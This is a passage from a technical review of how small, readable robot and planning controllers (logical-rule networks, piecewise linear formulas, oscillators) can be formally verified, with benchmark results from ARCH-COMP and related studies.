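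Kresse and Lampert do not verify any property of these controllers, but they call this kind of network promising for verification, citing the 2025 experiments with personal data. A proof about a robot would also have to include its equations of motion, which are not logical formulas. For a controller with few inputs, a program might get round this by listing every region of inputs that gives a constant action. The action changes only when an input crosses a threshold, so two inputs give at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 such regions. Four inputs would give almost 17 million, and with 376 inputs the method is infeasible.

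### Rules built from AND and OR

Other researchers have verified controllers made of logical rules, although in planning problems rather than robotics. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026), Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues tested networks whose hidden neurons are logical formulas. Each neuron joins a selection of true-or-false conditions, such as "y ≤ 5", with either AND or OR. Each action's score is the sum of the weights of the true formulas, and the controller takes the permitted action with the highest score.

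Putrich and colleagues trained formula networks for 26 tasks in which the controller had to reach a goal while avoiding failure states. In one task, it drove a truck along a line of places where the truck might slip on ice. For each task, the formula networks learned to copy either an ordinary network's choice of action or its scores for all the actions. The verifier grouped similar states, checked which groups the controller could reach, and divided the groups further until it had an answer or 24 hours had passed.

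| Controller | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Out of time | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% | 6% |
| Formula network copying actions | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% | 5% |
| Formula network copying scores | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% | 12% |

The verifier finished far more often on the formula networks. In the two most extreme cases, its running time fell from 1,523 seconds to 35 and from 22,528 seconds to 43. Both formula networks in those cases were safe.

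However, nearly all the additional answers were "unsafe", and neither kind of formula network gave more proofs of safety than the ordinary networks did. Putrich and colleagues also found failures in 18 of the 21 unfinished ordinary networks by running them, so an engineer could have discovered most of these problems without a verifier.

Several other differences make it hard to attribute the time saved to the logical form. The ordinary networks were verified with Marabou, a specialised solver, and the formula networks with Z3, a general one. Putrich and colleagues also trained several formula networks for each task and counted the one with the best verification result, but had only one ordinary network per task. Finally, the networks that copied scores reached the goal much less often, and a controller that never reaches the goal still counts as safe if it avoids failure states.

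Within the same kind of network, the rules contained 6 to 8 conditions on average when the conditions came from the task's own description, such as "x = y + 1". They contained 47 to 65 when each condition only stated that one variable had one particular value. The shorter rules left 5 fewer cases unfinished for the networks that copied actions and 11 fewer for those that copied scores. They should also be easier to read, although nobody tested this on people.

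### A few linear formulas

Tian and colleagues keep the actions continuous and restrict the controller to linear formulas. They divide the range of states into boxes and use one formula per action in each box. During training, a neural network supplies the coefficients. It receives only the edges of the box, so the coefficients are the same everywhere inside it. After training, a program extracts the formulas and discards the network. This conversion is exact, so anything proved about the formulas also holds for the trained controller.

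One controller has two inputs and divides the input space into four boxes, each with its own linear formula for the action. In the box where both inputs are negative, the action is −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂. In the box where both are positive, it is −0.30 − 1.90x₁ − 1.94x₂. The coefficients for the other two boxes lie between these. A reader can see that the controller uses almost the same formula everywhere, which would be very hard to see from the weights of the network that produced the coefficients.

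Tian and colleagues calculated reachable sets for eight control tasks and compared their controllers, which are formulas produced from networks, with ordinary networks trained for the same tasks. The largest speed-up was 438-fold. Verisig 2.0, an older tool, took 1,443 seconds on a network with four layers of 200 neurons, while the new method took 3.29 seconds. Another tool, Polar, took 157 seconds on the same network. In a different task, on a network with two layers of 20 neurons, Polar took only about 1.4 times as long as the new method. The speed-up depends heavily on the size of the network chosen for comparison, because the time for the formulas hardly changes with the size of the network that produced them.

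The method also handled two tasks on which both other tools failed, CartPole and a quadrotor with 12 inputs. CartPole needed 16 boxes. The quadrotor needed only one, so its controller is three linear formulas with 39 numbers in all. Much of the advantage on the quadrotor came from finding that a plain linear controller was good enough. When Tian and colleagues allowed only a constant action in each box, CartPole needed 254 boxes and the quadrotor needed 412.

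In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, Wabartha and Pineau (2024) limit a controller to at most 8 or 64 linear formulas and let a neural network choose between them. An ordinary ReLU controller is also piecewise linear, but they found that even a small one used a different formula at about 950 of the 1,000 steps in a run. Across a set of simulated robots, the average scores were 0.81 with 8 formulas, 0.85 with 64 and 0.87 for an ordinary network.

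In a maze, a four-legged robot alternated between two formulas to walk straight and between two others to turn. By watching which formulas are chosen, an engineer can see what the robot is doing and which inputs affect its movement at that moment. But the network that chooses the formulas has three layers of 1,024 neurons in the robot tasks, and Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that it remains opaque. A verifier would have to analyse that network as well, so having only eight formulas would not make a proof easy.

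In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) replace the opaque choice of formula with a simple rule. Each formula has a reference point, and the controller uses the formula whose point is nearest to the current state. The boundary between neighbouring regions is a straight line, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions, so both the choice and the action are easy to write down for a verifier.

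Deproost and colleagues use the original network's Q-values, as VIPER does, to decide where more formulas are needed. They add reference points in states where the current formula's action has a low Q-value. But a Q-value can be low because no action would help, for instance when a pole has already tipped too far. Adding a formula for such states makes the controller longer without improving it. VIPER's weighting largely avoids this because it compares the actions available in the same state.

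## Verifying the whole control loop

Writing a controller as a tree or a few formulas makes its actions easier to work out. But a property such as "the car never hits the obstacle" also depends on the plant (the system being controlled), so a verification tool has to analyze the controller and the plant together.

### Following a set of states through the loop

Reachability analysis takes a whole set of states round the loop at once. For a controller that acts at fixed intervals, the tool repeats four steps:

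1. Enclose all the states the plant could be in (at first, the starting states) in a simple shape such as a box.
2. Calculate limits on the actions the controller could take from those states, using bound propagation or a similar method.
3. Move the states through the plant's equations under those actions until the next control step, and enclose the result in a new shape.
4. Check that no state along the way is unsafe, then start again from the new shape.

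If no shape touches the unsafe region, the property holds for every starting state. If one does, the system may actually be able to reach that region, or the shape may include states the system can't reach.

Suppose a plant in state x moves to x + u, and the controller outputs u = −0.5x. Each step halves x, so states between −1 and 1 move to between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that analyses the plant and controller separately computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u, adds it to the range of x, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. This range is too wide because it includes impossible combinations such as x = 1 with u = 0.5, when the controller would output −0.5 at x = 1. After ten steps, the computed range extends to about 58 in each direction, although the true states are within 0.001 of zero.

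That controller consists of a single number, so small size does not prevent the problem. Everett tested several methods on a network with only ten ReLUs that controls the position and speed of a moving object. A method that analysed the network and plant separately computed a region about 650,000 times as large as the smallest box around the simulated states. Keeping the link between state and action reduced this to about 1,600 times and took slightly less time. Splitting the starting set into 16 pieces reduced it further, to about 35 times, and still took only a quarter of a second.

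However, the computation needed for splitting rises quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each variable produces 16 pieces for a plant with four variables and 4,096 for a plant with 12.

### Proofs that do not unroll the loop

Reachability analysis usually covers a limited time. A proof for all time needs an invariant, which is a set of states that the loop never leaves once it is inside. In the example above, the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant, because one step takes every state in it to a state between −0.5 and 0.5. If an invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, the system is always safe. The tool has to analyse only one step to check that a set is an invariant.

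Engineers often describe invariants with functions. A barrier function gives every state a number, for example negative for starting states and positive for unsafe ones, and the proof shows that the loop never takes the number from negative to positive. A Lyapunov function proves stability. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. In the example, x² is a Lyapunov function because each step cuts it to a quarter.

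Finding such a function is hard, and Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, note that it can be intractable for plants with many state variables, especially when the controller is a network with many parameters. They combined the two approaches for a simulated racing car that steers by laser distance readings. They divided tracks into five kinds of segment and used reachability analysis to prove that the car gets through each kind. They also showed that the car always leaves one segment in a state from which it can safely start the next, so together the proofs cover tracks of any length.

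The networks had two layers of 32 neurons and accounted for little of the verification time. For a 90-degree right turn, Ivanov and colleagues split the starting states into 1,000 pieces. Each piece took 5.8 hours to verify on average, including 0.31 hours to pass sets of states through the networks. Much of the difficulty came from the laser sensor, because the tool had to follow both cases whenever a ray could hit either of two walls.

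Shrinking these networks would therefore save at most about 5% of the time directly. It might save more if the smaller network also reacted less sharply to its inputs. Ivanov and colleagues found the 120-degree turn harder to verify partly because the car has to steer more drastically there. This makes its networks more sensitive to small input changes, which amplifies the over-estimate.

### Twelve benchmarks on the same hardware

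The annual ARCH-COMP competition is the broadest comparison of tools for verifying whole control loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools needed for a proof. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at intervals, so its times are not comparable.

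| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Navigation, trained on sets | 2 × 64 | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64 | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
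| Unicycle | 1 × 500 | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 4 | 40 | no proof | no result | no proof |

The number of neurons does not predict these times well. All three tools took between 7 and 11 seconds on the unicycle controller, which has 500 neurons, while CORA took nearly seven minutes on one of the navigation controllers, which has 128.

The two navigation controllers provide the cleanest comparison. Both steer a robot past an obstacle to a goal from the same starting states, and their networks are the same size. They were trained differently, which made one about 180 times faster to verify than the other with CORA and six times faster with CROWN-Reach.

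### Training on sets of states

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this kind of training works. It uses two networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates the total reward to follow. At each step, the training program:

1. surrounds the current state with a small box, which represents all the readings that sensor errors could produce
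2. passes the whole box through the actor to get a set containing every action it might take
3. carries out the action at the centre of that set
4. adjusts the actor's weights to increase the critic's estimate for the central action and to make the set of actions smaller

The sets are zonotopes. A zonotope contains every point formed by adding to a centre a fixed list of directions, each scaled by a number from −1 to 1. Unlike an ordinary box, a zonotope can be slanted, so it can represent two quantities that vary together. The program penalises the logarithm of the set's width.

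In effect, the penalty favours controllers that react less sharply. If the controller is u = −kx and the box extends 0.1 either side of the state, the set of actions is 0.2k wide, so a smaller k narrows it. In the earlier example, lowering k from 0.5 to 0.1 would shrink the range computed after ten steps from ±58 to ±2.6. But the real system would also settle more slowly. After ten steps, x could still be as far as 0.35 from zero, instead of 0.001.

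Wendl and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulated drone that moves only up and down. Their most robust controller moved more slowly than the others, so it reached the goal later. On the navigation task, the simplest version of set-based training took 4.35 seconds per ten rounds, compared with 2.35 for ordinary training, but tools could verify controllers trained on sets under disturbances up to nine times as large. Training against individual worst-case disturbances did not improve the performance that a tool could guarantee.

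CORA's 180-fold speed-up may overstate the benefit of training on sets, because the same research group develops CORA and the training method, and both use zonotopes. But training on sets also helped two other tools in Wendl and colleagues' tests. NNV took 1,903 seconds to verify the controller trained on sets and could not verify the ordinary one. CROWN-Reach needed to split the starting set into 25 pieces for the controller trained on sets and 640 for the ordinary one.

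### How the plant and the requirement affect the time

The attitude and quadrotor controllers have the same layout, but CROWN-Reach took about a thousand times as long on the quadrotor. The attitude benchmark models a rotating body with six state variables, each starting within a range 0.01 wide. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and six of them start within ranges 0.8 wide. CROWN-Reach split these starting states into 1,024 pieces. The total time divided by the number of pieces is 3.4 seconds, about as long as the entire attitude benchmark took, although the pieces ran in parallel.

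The choice of tool also made a large difference. CORA verified the same quadrotor controller in 33 seconds, while JuliaReach verified it only after its developers had narrowed each of the six ranges to a hundredth of its width.

No tool has solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the form of this requirement. The speed is calculated from two velocities and the distance from two positions, both using square roots, so the safe region has a curved boundary.

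The starting states probably contribute as well. The closest and fastest one has a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, which leaves almost no room for an over-estimate. JuliaReach did find a proof when the range of starting velocities was halved, which reduces the highest speed at that distance to 0.198, less than half the limit.

Some benchmarks have requirements that are impossible to meet. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It uses nine networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice, each with five layers of 20 neurons. The pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other one, descending towards it, and is required to stay more than 100 feet away for ten seconds.

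CORA and CROWN-Reach each took less than 0.4 seconds per case. They proved the property for a descent of 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, the result depended on how hard the pilot was assumed to pull up. Under the benchmark's equations, no controller could have passed at 25.5. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if the pilot pulls up as hard as the rules allow.

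Finding a violation is often quick because one bad run is enough. In the double-pendulum benchmark, all three tools found a violation for one of the two controllers in under six seconds. The other controller had a different requirement. CROWN-Reach took 67 seconds to prove that the controller met it, JuliaReach took 14 minutes, and CORA could not prove it.

Published times also go out of date quickly. *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) reported 305 seconds for a cruise controller with the same layout, plant, starting states and requirement as the one in the table. The tools now need 0.5 to 3.2 seconds. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote part of the software. The times also depend on expert work, because developers tune their tools'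 settings for individual benchmarks.

### Frequent control steps

A controller that acts more often can correct its mistakes sooner, but a tool must then analyse more steps to cover the same period. The CartPole controller in ARCH-COMP acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps, ten times as many as the quadrotor's. Only CORA produced a proof, for starting ranges 40% as wide as the benchmark requires. With four state variables, those ranges contain less than 3% of the full set of starting states. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent steps increase the over-estimate.

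In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) measured the effect of frequency on one controller, which steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated which cells it could move to from each one. They then counted the cells from which it was certain to stay on the runway.

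| Control steps per second | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

Rounding to whole cells explains much of this. Suppose an object moves one cell to the right every second. With one step per second, everything in cell 0 moves to cell 1. With ten steps per second, the object moves a tenth of a cell per step, so a tool that records only whole cells has to keep cell 0 and add cell 1. The next step adds cell 2, and so on. After a second, the tool has 11 possible cells, although the object can only be in cell 1.

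ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided counting steps by treating the controller as if it acted continuously. In each cell, they replaced the network with a linear formula plus a margin of error, so that CORA could analyse the movement as an ordinary system of equations. This analysis classified 84% of the cells as safe. However, they had estimated the margins from samples. When they tried to confirm the margins with network verifiers, the verifiers failed on about 80% of the cells and found the margin too small in a few others. The 84% is therefore a promising estimate that has not been proved.

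More frequent control does not always make verification harder. For a braking system that also relies on camera images, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports 2,669 states proved safe at five control steps per second, 5,739 at ten and 6,035 at twenty. The method behind these figures follows three control steps together before rounding to cells. Rounding after every step cut the number of states proved safe at ten steps per second to 390, but it also cut graphics-processor time from 374 hours to about 125. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer hardly changed the number of states proved safe.

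### Controllers with one exact action per cell

Restricting the kind of computation a controller performs can remove part of the over-estimate. In Kresse and Lampert's lookup-table controllers, the input thresholds divide the state space into cells with one action each. A tool can therefore split a set of states at the cell boundaries and look up the exact action for each piece, so only the plant's equations introduce an over-estimate.

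Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, used this to repair controllers as well as verify them. When their program finds states that could lead to a violation, it looks for safer actions. If it is already too late to avoid the violation, the program goes back one control step and tries again. It then changes the controller's action only in the affected cells.

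For a cruise-control task, the program repaired and verified five controllers in about 19 seconds each, given only the requirement that the cars must not collide. When it was also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, it took about two seconds. The proofs cover all future time because the computed set of states eventually stopped growing.

Kresse and colleagues also tried repairing controllers by retraining them on the failures and verifying them again. This took 25 seconds on average for lookup-table controllers and 1,760 seconds for ReLU networks. Some of the difference may come from the software, because the two types needed different verifiers.

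The group also verified three repaired controllers for a version of the docking task. This does not solve the ARCH-COMP benchmark, which specifies its own network. Repairing one of the controllers changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total, so it must have more than 330 million cells. That is too many for a person to read, but the program examines only the cells that the spacecraft might enter.

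In another task, which uses the navigation benchmark's equations, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the program could verify it only after changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether those cells contained rare failures or were flagged only because of the over-estimate.

### Experiments that vary the size

ARCH-COMP cannot show how much a smaller controller would help, because no two benchmarks differ only in controller size. Most differ in plant, starting states and duration. Apart from the navigation pair, the closest match is between two controllers for TORA, a cart on a spring with a swinging weight. Both have three layers of 20 neurons and perform the same task, but they use different activation functions. Their verification times differ by at most a factor of about two with each of the three tools.

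A few other studies do vary the size of the network while keeping the task the same:

- *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) tests networks that imitate a controller that plans several steps ahead. The time needed to prove stability grew exponentially with both the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer.
- *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) varies the number of neurons in the single hidden layer of a driving controller. It uses barrier functions and reports that the method copes well with larger networks.
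- *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) compares cruise controllers with two and four layers of 64 neurons. The analyses took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how finely the method approximated the problem.

The reachability calculation in Xiang and Shao's cruise-control experiment was also much faster with the small stand-in network. Fewer neurons therefore tend to shorten verification when nothing else changes, but how much depends on the method. Mixed-integer programming may have to consider separate cases for every unstable ReLU. A barrier proof considers the network's behaviour over one step instead of hundreds, which may be why network size mattered less with that method.

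The number of linear regions in a network might predict verification time better than the number of neurons. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) describes a method that searches for invariants by going through a ReLU network's linear regions. Its running time depends on how many regions there are and how many corners each one has. The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method handled plants with up to eight variables on an ordinary computer, but only plants whose equations are linear.

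These studies do not settle whether a designer should prefer a few wide layers or many narrow ones. The mixed-integer study recommends depth, because what a network can represent grows faster with added layers than with added width, so a deep network can be smaller for the same task. But *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control for an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) warns that extra layers usually increase the over-estimate in faster, approximate methods. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues published cruise controllers with 3, 5, 7 and 10 layers of 20 neurons, which would suit a test of this, but they timed only the five-layer one.

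### Recurrent controllers

All the controllers in ARCH-COMP are feedforward networks, which have no memory, so the results do not cover neural circuit policies (NCPs) or other liquid networks. Neither do the studies that vary network size. Some of the software needed already exists, since *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists recurrent networks among the types for which NNV can compute reachable sets.

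Memory in the controller would make the problem larger, because a tool would have to track the neurons' states as well as the plant's. The driving NCP would add 19 variables to the car's own, whereas the largest plants in ARCH-COMP have 12. The neurons' equations are also harder to bound than a ReLU, because they multiply one neuron's state by a function of another's.

Verifying the driving NCP also requires a mathematical description of what its camera might see. In the taxiing study, a second neural network generated the images from the aircraft's position and heading, and the images were only 8 by 16 pixels. The rover's worm-based circuit would be a more realistic starting point. It has 11 neurons and receives the rover's position and heading directly, so a verification tool would have to track about 14 variables.

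## What small controllers can and cannot do

A controller that is easy to understand or verify is of little use if it performs badly. On many simulated robots and a few real ones, controllers with between four and a few thousand parameters have performed about as well as networks many times their size. Small controllers are more likely to perform worse than larger networks when a task has many inputs, uses camera images as input or requires a wide range of movements.

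### Linear controllers for simulated robots

The simplest controllers have no hidden neurons. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear controllers, in which each action is a weighted sum of the inputs, for six simulated robots. The HalfCheetah has 17 inputs and six motors, so its controller has 102 weights. The training method repeats three steps:

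1. Choose many small random changes to the weights.
2. For each change, run the robot once with the change added and once with it subtracted.
3. Move the weights towards the changes that earned more reward when added, and away from those that earned more when subtracted.

The table compares the best average rewards with those of soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that trains neural networks, after the same amount of simulated experience. Mania and colleagues estimated the SAC figures from published charts.

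| Robot | Linear controller | Network trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,306 | about 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,205 | about 3,500 |
| Ant | 2,072 | about 2,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,024 | about 11,500 |

The linear controller earned less than half as much on the HalfCheetah, where Kresse and Lampert's lookup-table controllers also fell behind. On the humanoid, linear controllers averaged a reward of more than 11,500, the highest reported at the time. A linear controller for the humanoid has 376 inputs and 17 motors, and therefore 6,392 weights. That is too many for a person to read, but verification would involve no unstable neurons, so all the difficulty would come from the plant.

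A controller can earn a high reward without walking well. The humanoid earns 5 points per step for not falling, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training from 100 random starting points, some humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards. Training succeeded about 70% of the time on most robots but only 20% on Walker2d. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) concluded that these benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning to walk reasonably.

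### Equations and fuzzy rules for cart-pole

*Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) compares three kinds of readable controller with five other methods on cart-pole. All eight methods used the same 10,000 recorded steps, with no experiments allowed on the cart-pole itself. A controller received a penalty for each step when the pole or cart was too far from its target, and a larger one after a failure.

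Two of the readable kinds use fuzzy rules. Each rule assigns an action to a certain kind of state and applies to a degree between 0 and 1. The controller averages these actions, giving more weight to rules that better fit the current state. Two rules, with 19 numbers in all, were enough to balance the pole. The table shows the average penalties; lower is better.

| Controller | Penalty |
|---|---|
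| Fuzzy rules using every input | 2.69 |
| Short equation | 2.71 |
| Fuzzy rules using selected inputs | 2.80 |
| Neural network that outputs the action | 2.83 |
| Linear formula from control theory (LQR) | 3.01 |
| Hand-tuned industrial controller (PID) | 3.04 |
| Planner that searches for actions at every step | 4.20 |
| Neural network that scores actions | 5.4 |

The readable controllers performed no worse on cart-pole, but it is an easy test because a linear formula can solve it. One of their equations is 6.98 × angle + 2 × angular velocity + cart position + 0.94 × cart velocity. An engineer would recognise its form, since the LQR formula also weights the angle between three and four times as heavily as the angular velocity.

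The planner had the lowest penalty, 1.25, on a model of the plant learned from the data, but it did much worse on the plant itself. It had probably exploited errors in the model, which a controller with few parameters has less freedom to do.

Hein and colleagues also trained an equation for a physical cart-pole with cheap, noisy sensors. It had 50 possible inputs, covering the last ten steps, and used five of them:

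25·θ(t) − θ(t−9) / (0.65 + ω(t−8)) + p(t−7) + v(t−1)

Here θ is the pole's angle, ω its angular velocity, p the cart's position and v its velocity. The equation balanced the pole on the first attempt. A reader can also see a possible fault in it, because the second term can become enormous when ω(t−8) is close to −0.65. Checking whether the pole ever reaches that velocity requires analysing the plant as well.

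### A swimmer with four parameters

*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control* (Bhattasali, Zador and Engel, 2022) describes a controller with four trainable parameters for a simulated swimmer with five joints. The controller's wiring follows the circuit that *C. elegans* uses to swim. An oscillator bends the first joint from side to side. At each later joint, the controller activates the muscle on the side that the joint in front is bent towards and inhibits the opposite muscle.

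The weights start at 1 or −1, so if one joint is bent by 0.6 to the left, the next accelerates to the left with a strength of 0.6. The bend travels down the body as a wave, so the swimmer moves forward even before training.

After training, the controller scored slightly lower than a network with 73,226 parameters and higher than a network with 74. Adding or removing copies of the circuit for one joint also let it work on swimmers with more or fewer joints. An ordinary network would need a new set of inputs and outputs for each body.

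The count of four parameters leaves out much of the design. The controller reuses the same weights at every joint, and would have 30 parameters if it didn't. The designers also chose the rhythm, the wiring and whether each connection excites or inhibits. When they left that last choice to training, the sparse network failed to learn the task, but a densely connected network with the same layers succeeded. Sharing weights leaves a person fewer weights to read, but a verifier would still have to analyse four units at each joint, or 20 in total.

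### Oscillators compared with larger networks

*Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* (Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova, 2026) compares controllers more systematically, on a simulated four-legged robot with eight hinges. In one type of controller, each hinge has an oscillator made of two neurons. One neuron excites the other, which inhibits it with equal strength, producing a steady rhythm. Eight separate oscillators have eight parameters. Connecting every pair of oscillators adds 28, for a total of 36.

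The group trained the oscillators with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries many sets of parameters and concentrates its search around the best ones. They trained ordinary networks both with CMA-ES and with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The table gives the score of the best design in each category, with its number of parameters in brackets. Scores are comparable only within a row.

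| Goal | Oscillators | Networks, CMA-ES | Networks, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.63 (36) | 0.90 (216) | 0.93 (5,256) |
| Speed with little effort | 117 (30) | 81 (72) | −0.2 (72) |
| Steady walking at a set speed | 11.2 (36) | 12.7 (280) | 11.2 (216) |

Godin-Dubois and colleagues count 10,065 parameters for the fastest network, but almost half belong to the critic, which only the training program uses. An engineer would have to verify only the 5,256 that control the robot. That is still about 24 times as many as the best CMA-ES network has, and the fastest network scores only 3% higher.

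The oscillators were slower but did best when the reward penalised effort. Many networks learned to avoid that penalty by hardly moving, whereas oscillators produce a rhythm from the start. The group used standard training settings, so a better-tuned PPO might have overcome this problem.

The oscillators produced a narrower range of gaits than the networks. They also receive no outside input, so the robot repeats the same rhythm even if it stumbles. This makes the controller very easy to analyse, because an engineer could calculate all the commands in advance.

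### A robot whose body does part of the control

Tao, Nabae and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Design of Neural and Muscle Network Based on Embodied Perceptron Representation*, trained a simulated robot with front wheels and two hind legs to walk using a controller with only one or two hidden neurons. It walked about as far as with larger networks because the group optimised the robot's muscles together with the controller. Without the muscle optimisation, networks often needed more than 16 neurons for comparable results.

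Each leg has three joints and ten artificial muscles, which behave like a small neural network:

1. The joint angles determine how far each muscle stretches. This is a weighted sum, and the weights are the lengths of the muscle's lever arms.
2. A stretched muscle pulls and a slack one does not. The pull grows with the square of the stretch, so the muscle acts like a curved ReLU.
3. The lever arms turn the pulls into torques at the joints, which is another weighted sum.

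A muscle can turn a joint back without any signal from the controller. Suppose the muscle has a lever arm of 0.1 and a stiffness of 100. Turning the joint by 0.1 radians stretches the muscle by 0.01. Multiplying the stretch by the stiffness and squaring the result gives a pull of 1, which the lever arm converts into a torque of 0.1 that turns the joint back. At 0.2 radians the torque is 0.4. If the joint turns the other way, the muscle goes slack and the torque is zero.

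The one-neuron controller would be very easy to verify on its own, but doing so would establish almost nothing about whether the robot stays upright. To verify the whole loop, a tool would also have to analyse 20 muscles. Each can be slack or taut, which gives up to about a million combinations, and the squared force is harder to represent than a ReLU's straight lines. Moving complexity from the network into the plant shrinks the controller but doesn't necessarily make the loop easier to verify.

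People might benefit more, because an engineer can measure a muscle's stiffness and lever arm and knows from mechanics what a spring does, whereas a network's weights have no such familiar meaning. But real muscles wear and stretch, and then the plant no longer matches the equations used in a proof. Tao and colleagues tested only one walking task, in simulation, and note that their method sometimes produces physically infeasible muscle designs.

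### Where size starts to matter

Some readable controllers grow quickly with the number of inputs. A fuzzy rule like those Hein and colleagues used needs nine numbers for cart-pole's four inputs, but would need 753 for the humanoid's 376 inputs. Hein and colleagues warn that such rules stop being interpretable with many inputs, so one of their methods selects which inputs to use. Kohler and colleagues' small controllers also failed on Seaquest, which has 180 inputs.

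Training can also limit what small controllers achieve. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) reports that linear controllers learned reasonably well by imitation on simpler robots but were not competitive on the Ant and the humanoid. Mania and colleagues had already found good linear controllers for the humanoid, so the difficulty there was probably finding the weights rather than the linear form.

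A linear formula works poorly on images because it gives each pixel a fixed weight, while an obstacle can appear anywhere in the picture. The 19-neuron driving controller avoided this problem only by using a much larger convolutional front end.

Larger networks also do better when a controller must handle a wide range of movements. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained controllers that make a humanoid copy recorded human movements. Increasing the network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters raised the success rate on unfamiliar movements from 98.0% to 99.6%, which reduced failures on the 7,016 test clips from about 140 to about 28. The average position error fell only from 27.7 to 23.8 millimetres.

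*Humanoid-GPT* (2026) also reports consistent gains from larger networks and more data. However, *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) found that a medium-sized transformer matched or beat a much larger conventional network, and that enlarging the transformer further helped little. A suitable architecture can therefore make up for some of the difference in size.

A small controller can sometimes handle a wide variety of plants. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) flew ten different real quadrotors, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, with a single recurrent network of 2,084 parameters. They first trained 1,000 networks, each about 55 times larger and specialised for one simulated quadrotor, and then trained the small one to imitate them all. The small network's memory lets it adjust to a new aircraft within milliseconds, but also makes it harder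 to verify, as memory would for the driving NCP.

### Robot policies with billions of parameters

Much current robotics research uses vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that most of the recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, while a newer group has fewer than a billion. The main models they compare range from 450 million parameters to 55 billion, the size of RT-2 from 2023.

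According to *H-VLA* (2026), the widely used π0.5 has 3.3 billion parameters, about 1.6 million times as many as the quadrotor controller, and takes 73 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card to compute its next 50 actions. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry built on π0.5 that assigns 14 tasks to an agent based on the language model GPT-6 Astra, which could solve some tasks that the robot policy could not.

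These models can do things that no small controller has done, such as cleaning homes that were not in their training data. They are also far too large for current tools for verifying control loops, whose benchmark controllers have at most a thousand neurons. Researchers instead inspect them by changing part of the model or its instructions and watching what the robot does.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for internal activity related to concepts such as speed and direction, then amplified it to change how a robot moved. They say such methods fall far short of classical robotics, where engineers have explicit equations for the robot and its controller.

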